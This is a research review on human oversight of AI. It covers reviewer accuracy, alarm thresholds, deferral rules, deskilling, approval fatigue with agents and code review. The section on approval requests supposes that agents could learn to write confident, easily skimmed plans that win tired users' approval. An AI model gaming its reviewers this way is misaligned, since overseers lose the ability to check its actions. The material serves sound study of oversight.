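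In one model, whether AI advice improves accuracy depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. With little overlap, a person with AI advice is more accurate than either alone until the AI improves enough to do better by itself. With moderate overlap, advice from a weak AI makes the person less accurate, and the advice helps only once the AI is strong enough. With high overlap, a person with AI advice is never the most accurate option, so as the AI improves, the best choice changes directly from the person alone to the AI alone. In all three cases the AI alone is eventually the most accurate, but only because the model assumes that people never learn to use the advice better.

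Applying any of this requires the person's and the AI's judgements on the same cases, along with the correct answers. Separate accuracy figures aren't enough. Amin and colleagues cite a 2025 proof that, without such joint data, no method can guarantee that combining the predictions will do better than the individual predictions, except under restrictive conditions.

### Human monitors as signal detectors

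A more suspicious reviewer catches more errors but also rejects more right answers, so *w* and *r* tend to rise together. Signal detection theory describes this trade-off by separating an observer's sensitivity (how well she can tell two situations apart) from her threshold (how much evidence she needs before reacting). *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies the theory to people who look for errors in an AI's output. In that setting, *w* is the reviewer's hit rate and *r* is her false-alarm rate.

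The simplest version of the theory assumes that the evidence of an error follows one bell curve for right answers and another of the same width, further to the right, for wrong ones. The distance between the peaks measures sensitivity:

*d*′ = *z*(*w*) − *z*(*r*)

Here *z* converts a share into a number of standard deviations. For the reviewer with *w* = 0.4 and *r* = 0.05, *d*′ is −0.25 + 1.64, or about 1.39. Her threshold is easier to change than *d*′. To maximise accuracy, she should override an answer only when the evidence is more than *a* / [(1 − *a*)*c*] times as likely to come from a wrong answer as from a right one. The table compares her fixed threshold with the best one for each system.

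| AI alone | With the reviewer's fixed threshold | With the best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 76.1% | 76.3% |
| 80% | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| 90% | 88.7% | 90.5% |
| 95% | 91.9% | 95.1% |
| 99% | 94.4% | 99.0% |

Her fixed threshold is almost ideal for the two weaker systems. With the 95 percent system, she should override only about 4 answers in 1,000, which would add about one right answer per 1,000 reviewed. An ideal threshold therefore prevents the harm but adds almost no benefit. To gain more, she would have to get better at recognising errors. People are also unlikely to adjust their thresholds this precisely. *Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier evidence that people who use automated aids shift their thresholds in the right direction but not far enough.

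In many workplaces, the machine also has a threshold for raising an alarm. *Systems with Human Monitors* (Sorkin and Woods, 1985) analysed cockpits, factories and power-plant control rooms where a person checks the data after an automated monitor raises an alarm. It treated the person and the monitor as two noisy observers whose errors partly overlap. Engineers usually set the threshold to give the monitor alone the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this doesn't give the best results for the person and monitor together, and that setting the threshold to suit the person's workload could bring large gains.

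When dangerous events are rare, false alarms can outnumber true ones. Suppose an alarm detects 90 percent of collapsed lungs and goes off on 5 percent of healthy films. If one film in 100 shows a collapse, 1,000 films produce 9 true alarms and about 50 false ones. A doctor who finds that about five in six alarms are false may respond slowly or stop checking, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) reports Sorkin and Woods's finding that a person with an alarm may do better than a person alone only when false alarms are fairly rare.

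Their own experiments with student pilots gave a different result. The pilots steered a simulated aircraft while an alert warned them of possible collisions. When the alert produced four false alarms for every miss, instead of equal numbers of each, pilots complied with it less but detected conflicts and steered better. But more than half of the aircraft they encountered were real conflicts, so about 72 percent of the alarms were true even at the more sensitive setting. The result is therefore weak evidence about hospitals or control rooms where nearly every alarm is false.

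To set both thresholds well, an engineer has to know how common the events are, how harmful each kind of error is, and how sensitive the person and the machine are. The engineer also needs to know how much their errors overlap and how the person reacts to alarms and to silence, which depends on what else the person has to do.

### Learning to defer

A person can review only the cases on which the AI is weak. The override formula shows why this helps, because it applies to any group of cases. Suppose a system that is 95 percent accurate overall is 98 percent accurate on nine tenths of its cases and 68 percent accurate on the remaining tenth. If the reviewer from the first example checks only that tenth, accuracy on those cases rises to about 75 percent and overall accuracy rises to 95.7 percent. When she checked every case, overall accuracy fell to 91.9 percent.

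Software can choose those cases by the AI's confidence, as Jain and colleagues did with their fact-checking system. But a case that is hard for the AI may be even harder for the person. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, therefore train a model to compare the two. If mistakes are equally costly and asking the expert is free, it should hand over a case when

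P(expert is right on this case) ≥ P(model's best answer is right on this case)

They train the model by adding "defer" to its list of possible answers. For each training case, the model minimises

−log P(correct answer) − *E* × log P(defer)

where *E* is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. If the expert is right on a kind of case with probability *q*, the best the model can do is give "defer" a score of *q*/(1 + *q*) and each answer its true probability divided by 1 + *q*. With *q* at 0.9 and the best answer at 0.7, the scores are 0.47 and 0.37, so the model defers.

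Training the model and the deferral rule together also lets the model specialise. A simple model trained on two very different groups of patients may do badly on both. If the expert handles one group well, the model can be fitted mainly to the other.

Mozannar and Sontag tested the method on small photographs of ten kinds of object, with an expert simulated from labels people had given the photographs. The expert was right 95.2 percent of the time overall, but 91.0 percent of the time on cats and 97.8 percent on horses. The model classified about half of the images itself, getting 99.2 percent of those right, and left the rest to the expert. Together they were right 96.3 percent of the time, only about one percentage point better than the expert alone, but the expert had half as much work. A version that estimated the model's and the expert's confidence separately reached 95.1 percent accuracy.

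Higher overall accuracy can hide harm to one group. In another test, on offensive tweets, the version with separate confidence estimates deferred to a simulated expert who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and on other tweets. Yet the gap between the two groups in how often harmless tweets were flagged roughly doubled, from 0.226 with the classifier alone to 0.449.

To use learning to defer, a developer needs cases with both the correct answers and the expert's answers. Mozannar and Sontag had expert labels for only 5,000 images and used them to predict where the expert would be wrong on 50,000 others. The developer doesn't need to know what extra information the expert has, only where it leads to better answers. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) cites later methods that deal with missing expert labels, workload limits and conditions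 that change over time.

The same rule can include a fixed charge for each question to the expert. In *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (2026), whose method also learns when to involve a person, an AI with about 60 percent accuracy relied heavily on human input when it was free and became more selective as the cost rose. But these methods need new data if the expert changes. Amin and colleagues note that learning to defer treats the person's decisions as fixed, though someone who receives only hard cases may tire or start to judge them differently.

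### Reviewers with a queue

A fixed charge also ignores the other people waiting. If a radiologist already has 30 films to read, one more delays every film behind it. Wang and Rachev (2026), in *Operating Imperfect AI*, model a team of reviewers as a queue and derive a rule for when to send the team a task:

expected cost of leaving it to the AI ≥ fee for the review + price of congestion

Adding a task to the team's queue is expected to do more harm later if the queue is already long, so a busy team should receive only the riskiest tasks. If the AI becomes less reliable, for instance because fraudsters find a new trick, the team should receive more tasks, provided that the extra risk of relying on the AI outweighs the harm from longer queues later. Wang and Rachev assume that it does.

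No rule can make up for too few reviewers. Suppose a hospital takes 100 X-rays an hour. Its safety standard requires doctors to read 20 of them when the model is working normally and 50 when it is unreliable, which is a fifth of the time. The average is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 50, or 26 X-rays an hour. Two doctors who each read 12 an hour can read only 24, so they will keep falling behind unless the hospital hires another doctor, takes fewer X-rays or lowers its standard. A more accurate AI doesn't always solve the problem. *Flow-by-Flow* gives the example of an agency that halves its error rate while AI triples the number of applications, which leaves it with 50 percent more harmful approvals.

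Wang and Rachev simulated content moderation with ten tasks a minute and five reviewers. Each reviewer handled 1.2 tasks a minute, which makes 6 in total, although the paper gives 7.5. The combined cost of errors, labour and delay was 58.4 per minute with a fixed threshold, 27.0 with one that responded to the queue, and 26.1 with one that also responded to the AI's reliability, so almost all of the saving came from responding to the queue.

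But the comparison makes the changing thresholds look better than it should, because the fixed threshold sent people so few tasks that their queue was nearly always empty. A standard queueing formula with the paper's inputs gives a cost of about 24 for a fixed threshold that sends reviewers 4 tasks a minute, which is less than any of the three reported figures. So the simulation illustrates the rule but doesn't show how much money it would save.

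To use the rule, a manager needs to know how fast tasks arrive, how long reviews take, and what errors and delays cost. The manager also needs risk scores that track the AI's real chance of error, and a way to notice quickly when the scores become unreliable. Wang and Rachev assume that reviewers never make mistakes, however long the queue. The reviewer from the first example does make mistakes, so sending her a task would lower accuracy whenever the AI had more than an 86.5 percent chance of being right, even if she had nothing else to do.

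## Combined human and AI performance in experiments

The override formula predicts that the same reviewer will improve a weak AI's results and worsen a strong one's. Testing this requires measuring people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues pools experiments that measured all three. Their search found 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. The 74 that met their criteria describe 106 experiments with 370 results.

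### The average gain and the average loss

The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy, error and quality. Vaccaro and colleagues made the results comparable by converting each to Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference in units of the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary. For two groups with *n* people in total, the usual formula is

*g* = [1 − 3/(4*n* − 9)] × (combined average − baseline average) / pooled standard deviation

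The factor in square brackets corrects a bias in small samples and is already 0.99 with 100 people. By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95 percent interval 0.53 to 0.74), which is augmentation. They did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (*g* = −0.23, 95 percent interval −0.39 to −0.07), so the experiments did not show synergy on average. If scores in an experiment had a standard deviation of 10 points, people with AI would score 6.4 points above people alone and 2.3 points below the better of the two.

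Published experiments may overstate how much better people do with AI than alone, because journals tend to publish positive results more readily. Tests for this bias showed signs of it in the comparison with people alone, but not in the comparison with the person or AI alone, whichever did better.

Synergy also varied widely between experiments, and sampling error accounts for only about 2 percent of that variation. In decision tasks scored by accuracy, the combination beat both the human alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 results, or 44 percent. The average of −0.23 is therefore a poor predictor of what will happen in a particular hospital or office.

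### Differences between the experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues looked for features that might explain why some combinations succeeded. The table gives the average *g* for several groups of results, with 95 percent intervals in brackets.

| Group | Results | Compared with the better partner | Compared with people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI stronger than people | 249 | −0.54 (−0.71 to −0.37) | 0.74 (0.63 to 0.85) |
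| People stronger than AI | 121 | 0.46 (0.28 to 0.65) | 0.40 (0.25 to 0.54) |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 (−0.44 to −0.10) | 0.65 (0.54 to 0.76) |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 (−0.09 to 0.48) | 0.52 (0.11 to 0.93) |
| AI explained its output | 142 | −0.25 (−0.43 to −0.06) | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) |
| No explanation | 228 | −0.21 (−0.41 to −0.01) | 0.65 (0.52 to 0.78) |
| AI's confidence shown | 101 | −0.12 (−0.31 to 0.07) | 0.59 (0.47 to 0.71) |
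| Confidence not shown | 269 | −0.29 (−0.50 to −0.08) | 0.66 (0.52 to 0.81) |

The most important factor was whether the people or the AI performed better alone. People who were better than the AI improved with its help and outperformed both the AI and themselves working alone, while people who were worse than the AI improved even more but still did worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that stronger people may be better at judging when to trust the AI. However, the override formula predicts that people will do worse than a strong enough AI alone even if both groups have equally good judgement.

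Showing people the AI's explanations or confidence made no measurable difference, though researchers had studied both heavily. In decision tasks, people chose between options or gave a number, and in creation tasks they produced something open-ended, such as a text or an image. Combining people and AI had a significantly better effect in creation tasks than in decision tasks, but the average effect for creation tasks is based on only 34 results and could be zero or slightly negative. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest the difference arises because creative work contains routine parts that an AI can fill in while a person supplies the idea.

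Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI in advance. In one, physical therapists gave an AI feedback about a patient's features before it made its assessment, and accuracy reached 93 percent, compared with 75 percent for therapists alone and 87 percent for the AI alone. In another, software kept the images it expected to classify better than a person would and passed the rest to a person. Accuracy was 84 percent, compared with 67 percent for people alone and 75 percent for the AI alone. In the third, people edited summaries written by an AI and did slightly worse than people who wrote their own. Three experiments are too few to establish that dividing the work helps, but the image result fits the argument for learning to defer.

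### Practice with feedback

Most participants in these experiments had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined all 74 papers and found that a typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants saw the correct answer after each case.

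Results were somewhat better on average with feedback (*g* = 0.12) than without it (*g* = −0.17), but the difference could be due to chance. The difference was larger when the AI also explained its answers, with a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. Perhaps people need to see several explanations turn out right or wrong before they can tell good ones from bad ones.

This is weak evidence of cause and effect. The gain is based on 24 results, and its interval includes zero. No experiment randomly assigned people to get feedback or not, so the experiments that gave feedback may have differed from the others in other ways. Berger and colleagues checked the other features recorded in the meta-analysis one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same. Immediate feedback did help people in Li and Steyvers's experiment with coloured dots, but a gain that depends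 on such feedback may be hard to reproduce at work.

### Physicians with GPT-4

In the 2024 diagnostic trial described earlier, Ethan Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to use either GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources or those sources alone. The physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. Graders scored each physician's reasoning, including the possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, and the next steps. Access to GPT-4 raised the median score by only two points, to 76 percent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent, as Margondai and colleagues report.

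Two features of the trial favoured the model. The researchers wrote the prompt for GPT-4 alone, while the physicians wrote their own without training in how to do it. The scoring also rewarded completeness, which suits a model that readily lists every finding. Neither feature explains why access to the model barely helped the physicians. They had the full case in writing, as Bean's participants did, and could have pasted it into the model.

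Later trials found bigger gains for physicians but still no synergy. In 2025 Goh and colleagues reported a trial in which 92 physicians decided how to manage patients instead of diagnosing them. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and about the same as GPT-4 alone. Selin Everett and colleagues reported another trial that year, in which 70 clinicians worked with a customised version of GPT. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then wrote a comparison of the two views. Clinicians scored 85 percent when the AI gave its opinion first and 82 percent when they gave theirs first, compared with 75 percent for clinicians using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90 percent, but its lead over the clinicians who used it could be due to chance.

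The structured comparison may have helped by making disagreements hard to overlook, but the trials differ in too many ways to be sure. The two trials that planted errors in ChatGPT's advice used newer models, but neither had a group working without a model, so they don't settle the question.

### Gains among 667 people

Some researchers do report synergy. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2025) analysed data from 667 people who solved reasoning problems with and without a language model. GPT-4o raised their performance by 29 percentage points, and Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker model, raised it by 23.

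The analysis uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that separates a person's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In its simplest form,

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

Riedl and Weidmann estimate each person's ability when working alone and, separately, when working with AI. On their scale, a person whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50 percent chance of getting it right, and a person one unit above it has a 73 percent chance. They find that ability alone and ability with AI are distinct. People who were better at inferring what others know and think did better with AI, but no better alone. People with low ability gained the most from AI, although those with high ability still had the best results.

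The gains of 29 and 23 points are relative to people alone, so in Vaccaro and colleagues' terms they show augmentation, not synergy. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) makes the related criticism that studies comparing only people with and without AI can't show whether the AI replaced the person's contribution, added to it, or combined with it to produce something that neither the person nor the AI had alone.

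*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) tested the same two models, and Riedl and Weidmann probably analysed its data. The study turned 396 multiple-choice questions from a standard test of language models into conversations. Participants answered some questions alone and others after chatting with a model, and earned 10 cents for each correct answer. On mathematics questions, people with GPT-4o did better than people alone but worse than GPT-4o alone.

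Whether people using a model appear to outperform the model alone depends on how researchers test the model alone. On public leaderboards, models often have to answer with a single letter, which leaves them no room to work through a problem, and one leaderboard gives GPT-4o only 48 percent on high-school mathematics. Chang and colleagues also let the models answer freely, as they do in a chat, and GPT-4o then did well in mathematics. People using GPT-4o could therefore do worse than GPT-4o answering freely, but still appear to show synergy when compared with its single-letter score.

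Some participants answered by themselves before consulting the model. They then corrected 54 percent of their wrong answers and changed 10 percent of their right answers to wrong ones. If those rates were the same for everyone, consulting the model would raise the accuracy of anyone who scored below 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.10), or about 84 percent, unaided. This break-even calculation starts from the person's answer instead of the AI's.

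On individual questions, people did worse than the AI alone more often when the model was stronger. People with GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone on 57 percent of questions and better on 15 percent. People with Llama did worse than Llama alone on 39 percent and better on 44 percent. GPT-4o alone scored 25 points higher than Llama alone, but the difference between their users was only 5 to 9 points.

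Chang and colleagues also looked at conversations in which the user ended up with a wrong answer to a question that GPT-4o alone always got right. GPT-4o had given the user the right answer in only 36 percent of these conversations, no clear answer in 43 percent, and a wrong answer in 21 percent. Most of these users had asked something related instead of copying the question, even though it was on the screen, and they often left out a necessary fact. Much of the loss therefore happened before users had to decide whether to trust the model.

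The interaction also fixed some errors. On questions that GPT-4o alone almost always got wrong, nearly half of the users who answered correctly had received the right answer from GPT-4o during the chat, apparently because of how they worded their messages. The others answered correctly without getting the right answer from the model.

### Searching a flight manual

In *Seeking Information with RAG-Assistants*, Froma, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2026) found that people using an AI assistant clearly beat the assistant alone. They asked 112 people nine questions about a 406-page flight manual, such as what a pilot should do if a door opens in flight. Each participant had the manual and an assistant, which found the five most relevant passages in the manual and gave them to a language model to write the answer. The researchers randomly assigned each participant a model with 3, 8 or 70 billion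 parameters.

Froma and colleagues tested the assistants alone by giving them each question once, exactly as written. People with an assistant did better than the assistant alone at every model size, and those with the 8-billion-parameter model did about as well as those with the 70-billion-parameter one. Most people began by pasting in the question. If that failed, they split it into smaller questions, or found a relevant passage themselves and gave it to the assistant.

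Unlike the assistant alone, people could therefore open the manual and search as often as they liked, during a task that took 25 minutes on average. The fixed search step is a serious weakness in an assistant that gets one attempt, because the model can't use a passage the search missed. A program that rephrased the question and searched again might have closed some of the gap without a person. Froma and colleagues suggest testing several small models in such a setup.

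The experiment also had no group that used only the manual. People might have done just as well by looking up every answer in its 406 pages, although this seems unlikely, and participants relied on the manual alone for only 7 percent of their answers. The study therefore shows that people using a simple assistant can do better than the assistant alone, but not that they do better than people working without it. The test had only nine questions, so each right answer added 11 percentage points to a score, and a different set of questions could change the size of the gain.

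This helps explain the difference from the trial with physicians. GPT-4 alone received a complete case and a prompt prepared by researchers, so the physicians had little to add. The document assistant received only a question and the five passages its search returned, so its users could supply information it lacked. They could also check an answer by reading the source passage displayed in the interface, whereas a physician can't look up whether a diagnosis is correct.

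### Newer models

Nearly all the experiments in the 2024 meta-analysis predate capable language models. Many used simple statistical models, and in 65 of the 370 results the researchers had invented the AI's answers. The average loss might therefore be out of date. The data show signs of this, since the average *g* compared with the better partner was −0.56 for papers from 2020, −0.47 for 2021, 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for 2023. The last two averages are too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

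Newer experiments have not continued the trend. The 171 later results that Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone collected for *AutoAnalysis* again show a loss. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* suggests one reason, based on tests with GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people. On 952 questions about topics such as science, long documents and deception, the majority vote of several people was right 49.9 percent of the time, and GPT-5-mini was right 68.9 percent of the time. Software that chose between the people's answer and the model's, based on which seemed more confident, was right 69.3 percent of the time, or on about four more questions than GPT-5-mini alone.

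People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 percent of the questions. Always choosing the correct answer when either gave one would have raised accuracy to about 78 percent, but the software achieved less than a twentieth of that possible gain. It failed mainly because GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right. As models improve, the possible gain will shrink further on tasks like these unless people have something the model lacks.

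### Information from outside the experiment

In most of these experiments, the person and the AI see the same review, image or written case. But at work, a doctor may also have examined the patient, and a programmer may know why a colleague wrote code in an odd way. Having information the AI lacks should make synergy more likely. In the study by Agarwal and colleagues, radiologists benefited from patients' clinical histories, which the AI didn't have.

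Studies of people doing their own work show mixed results. Margondai and colleagues describe a trial in which 16 experienced programmers worked on software they knew deeply. With AI tools from early 2025, they took 19 percent longer, yet believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. In three field experiments with 4,867 programmers in total, those with an AI assistant completed 26 percent more tasks, and the least experienced gained most. If private knowledge were the main source of the gains, the experienced programmers should have benefited more. But the tools are old by now, the studies measured speed and output instead of accuracy, and none measured the AI alone, so they can't show whether synergy is more common at work than in the laboratory.

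### The better partner as a baseline

Comparing the combination with whichever of people or the AI did better alone is a demanding test, because nobody knows which that is until the experiment is over. The higher score may also be higher partly by chance. Suppose that people alone, the AI alone and the combination would all score 75 percent in the long run, and an experiment measures each with a typical error of 3 points. The higher of the two baselines will then average about 76.7 percent, so the combination will appear 1.7 points worse on average even though it is equally good. This effect matters mostly when people and the AI perform similarly, so it can't easily explain the loss of 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

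Across all tasks in the meta-analysis, people and AI together outperformed people alone by 0.64 on average and the AI alone by 0.30, although the interval for the second figure just includes zero (−0.03 to 0.62). An organisation that had to use one arrangement for every task would therefore have done well to combine them. But the advantage over the AI alone came entirely from tasks on which the AI was weaker than people, and few organisations would let the AI work alone on those. On tasks where the AI was stronger, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.53.

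Before combining its doctors with an AI, a hospital can test each separately on past cases to see which performs better. This comparison isn't possible when either the person or the AI can't do the task alone, as with laboratory work in biology. Vaccaro and colleagues excluded such tasks because they needed separate scores for people and AI, so their average leaves out some of the work where combining the two is most necessary.

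## Loss of skill and attention in people who supervise AI

A hospital that tests its doctors and its AI separately this year can't assume that the doctors will score the same next year. Working with the AI may change how well they read films without it, or how closely they look. The override formula used a fixed rate for how often a reviewer catches errors, but that rate could fall because she spends her days reviewing.

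### Bainbridge's argument about automation

Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), about people who run industrial plants and fly aircraft, is the classic argument for this worry. Engineers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator. The rest is mostly watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over from an automated system is harder than ordinary operation. Something has usually gone wrong already, so the operator needs more skill and a lighter workload than average. But skills fade without practice. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Someone who has only watched for years may have become a beginner again. She may also know less about the plant, because people can quickly recall only what they use often,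 and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens.

Even an operator who kept her skills would lack an up-to-date picture of the plant. Bainbridge noted that people who controlled processes by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has to take over in an emergency doesn't have that time.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. A lack of skill may also appear late, because the first people to monitor an automated plant still have the skills they gained from running it by hand, which their successors never acquired.

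Bainbridge argued that skills fade without use, but did not estimate how fast they fade or how much practice would preserve them. The loss depends on what the person still does. A doctor who carefully reads every film before signing a report practises much more of the original task than an operator who watches a steady dial.

### Why it is hard to watch for rare faults

Deskilling is the decline of a person's ability at a task after an automated system takes it over. Situation awareness is a person's perception and understanding of what is happening now. The emergency doctor may have lost no skill at reading films but lack situation awareness at the start of her shift because she doesn't know which patients are waiting. A few minutes with the notes would restore it.

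People are out of the loop when they have moved from doing a task to watching it and no longer follow it well enough to step in. Such a person can still be a "human in the loop", like the doctor who signs every draft without reading it.

Bainbridge cites experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. Engineers therefore add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm fails. Making operators log the readings does not solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control.

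People have little chance to learn to catch rare faults. Suppose a doctor reviews 100 of a model's reports a day, and one report in 1,000 is dangerously wrong. She will see about one every ten working days, and if she misses it, she may never find out. Because she finds nothing wrong on most days, she also comes to see looking closely as a waste of time.

If a company installs a computer because it can weigh more factors than people can, and faster, nobody can verify its decisions as it makes them. The person supervising it can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable.

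### Detection rates in colonoscopy

Colonoscopy offers a direct test of deskilling, because the same doctors perform it with and without AI. The AI marks suspected polyps on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer).

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and used it on some dates and not others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795)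 to 22.4 percent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

The study was observational, and the use of AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists and performed 1,382 examinations in the second period. The drop remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but they did not know why 37 percent of patients were examined. The doctors may also have hurried because they were busier, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent inspecting the bowel. About two thirds of the drop came from the five women among the 19 doctors. Their rate had been unusually high, at 37.5 percent, and may have fallen partly by chance. The men's rate fell by 2.9 percentage points, which could be due to chance alone.

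With the AI switched on, the same doctors detected adenomas in 25.3 percent of examinations, still below the 28.4 percent from before they had it. That difference could be due to chance. It may also be that the doctors' skills had declined and the AI made up only part of the loss, or that the later patients had fewer adenomas.

If the doctors' performance did decline, earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI, because, as Budzyń and colleagues point out, the doctors in those trials also alternated between examinations with and without AI. The difference between 25.3 percent with AI and 22.4 percent without it would overstate the tool's benefit if using the tool lowered the second figure.

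In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

| Study and doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, after its introduction |
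|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues: 19 experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Pedersen and colleagues: 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group clearly got better or worse at working without AI. The interval for the experienced doctors is still consistent with a fall to about 23 percent. The inexperienced doctors were gaining experience throughout, which could hide some loss of skill. Three of them also performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Missed polyps under 5 millimetres would not appear in these figures.

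Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary. They tested doctors after the AI was gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the Polish result as a "signal", its term for findings from a single study or a design open to confounding. Some evidence also suggests that AI can help beginners learn. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025), a retrospective study of six endoscopists, found that those who had trained with AI had better results in later colonoscopies.

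### A board game with and without an assistant

AI could also stop people from acquiring a skill if it lets them get through practice without learning from it. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (Li, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Othello, a board game won by the player with more of the 64 discs at the end. Unskilled players finished three partly played games. In the first, 111 of them could chat with GPT-5.5, which the researchers had given the best next move, while 100 others played alone. Everyone played the other two games alone.

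Participants with the assistant ended the first game with an average of 27.26 discs, compared with 21.52 for those without it. In the later games, their advantage was only 0.25 discs, with a 95 percent interval from −0.58 to 1.09. Even the top of that interval is less than a fifth of the advantage they had with the assistant. They still rated their own success in the later games higher than the other group rated theirs.

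The experiment shows that people can do well with an assistant without getting better at working alone, and that they may not notice they haven't improved. It is not evidence of deskilling, because it found no harm from a single assisted game.

How people used the assistant mattered more than whether they had it. Those who often asked for the next move did better in the assisted game and worse later. Those who explained their own thinking in at least 40 percent of their messages held 1.78 more discs in later games than people who had never had the assistant. But participants chose how to talk to the assistant, so those who explained their thinking may already have been more thoughtful players. Explaining was unrelated to skill measured before the assistant became available, which makes prior ability a less likely reason for the difference, but those measures were crude.

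Studying with a language model can also leave people knowing more. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomised experiment with 179 students, in which one group used only ChatGPT to learn about language models and another used any resources except language models. After three days, the ChatGPT group did better on average in an exam to which everyone could bring one page of notes. But students who were poor at questioning and checking the model gained little or even did worse. Unlike the Othello players, these students were trying to learn, and they spent at least nine hours studying.

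### Approval requests from AI agents

An agent that edits files or sends payments gives its user far more to watch than a model that classifies an X-ray. Mitchell and colleagues list the agent's written reasoning, its plans, its choice of tools, its instructions to those tools, and its exchanges with other agents. The agent produces this material faster than a person can read it. Users must also judge whether each action is safe while trying to get their own work done.

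Many agents ask for permission before certain actions. After many requests, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. To see why, suppose an agent makes 100 requests a day, one in 500 is harmful, and reading a request properly takes a minute. On average, the user has to read for more than eight hours over five days to find one harmful request, while approving them all unread takes a few minutes.

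A high approval rate doesn't prove that users are inattentive, because the agent's requests may have deserved approval. Mitchell and colleagues suggest also measuring how long people take to review each request. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or complicated requests take no longer than simple ones, users have probably stopped checking. Employers could also use these measurements to monitor their staff, and people who know they are being timed could leave a request open without reading it.

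Developers can reduce fatigue by making the agent ask for permission less often. In a post that Mitchell and colleagues cite, Anthropic presents an "auto mode" for its coding agent as "a safer way to skip permissions". The user then no longer checks the steps the agent takes without asking.

Fatigue could also affect later models. If developers train an agent to treat approvals as success, a tired user's quick approval counts as much as a careful one. The agent could then learn to write confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Wen and colleagues found a related effect with evaluators who had little time, but nobody has shown this happening in deployed agents.

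### Code review when AI multiplies output

Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it takes effect. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company before and after it introduced a "2x mandate" for its developers. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

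By the study's estimate, each developer was submitting 1.8 times as many pull requests at April 2026 levels of AI use. If people reviewed 68 percent of them, the number without any human review had grown about fivefold, and the number with human review had grown by more than a third. Yet the median reviewer still wrote comments on about three a month, which suggests that many of the additional reviews were approvals without comment.

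Some human review remained careful. AI-written pull requests received about 9 percent more human comments than others and took about 20 percent longer from the first human review to completion. There is also no clear sign that quality fell. The number of pull requests that undid earlier changes grew 1.4-fold, but pull requests overall grew faster, so their number per submitted change fell by about a fifth. However, developers undo only the mistakes they notice, and they may notice fewer with less human review.

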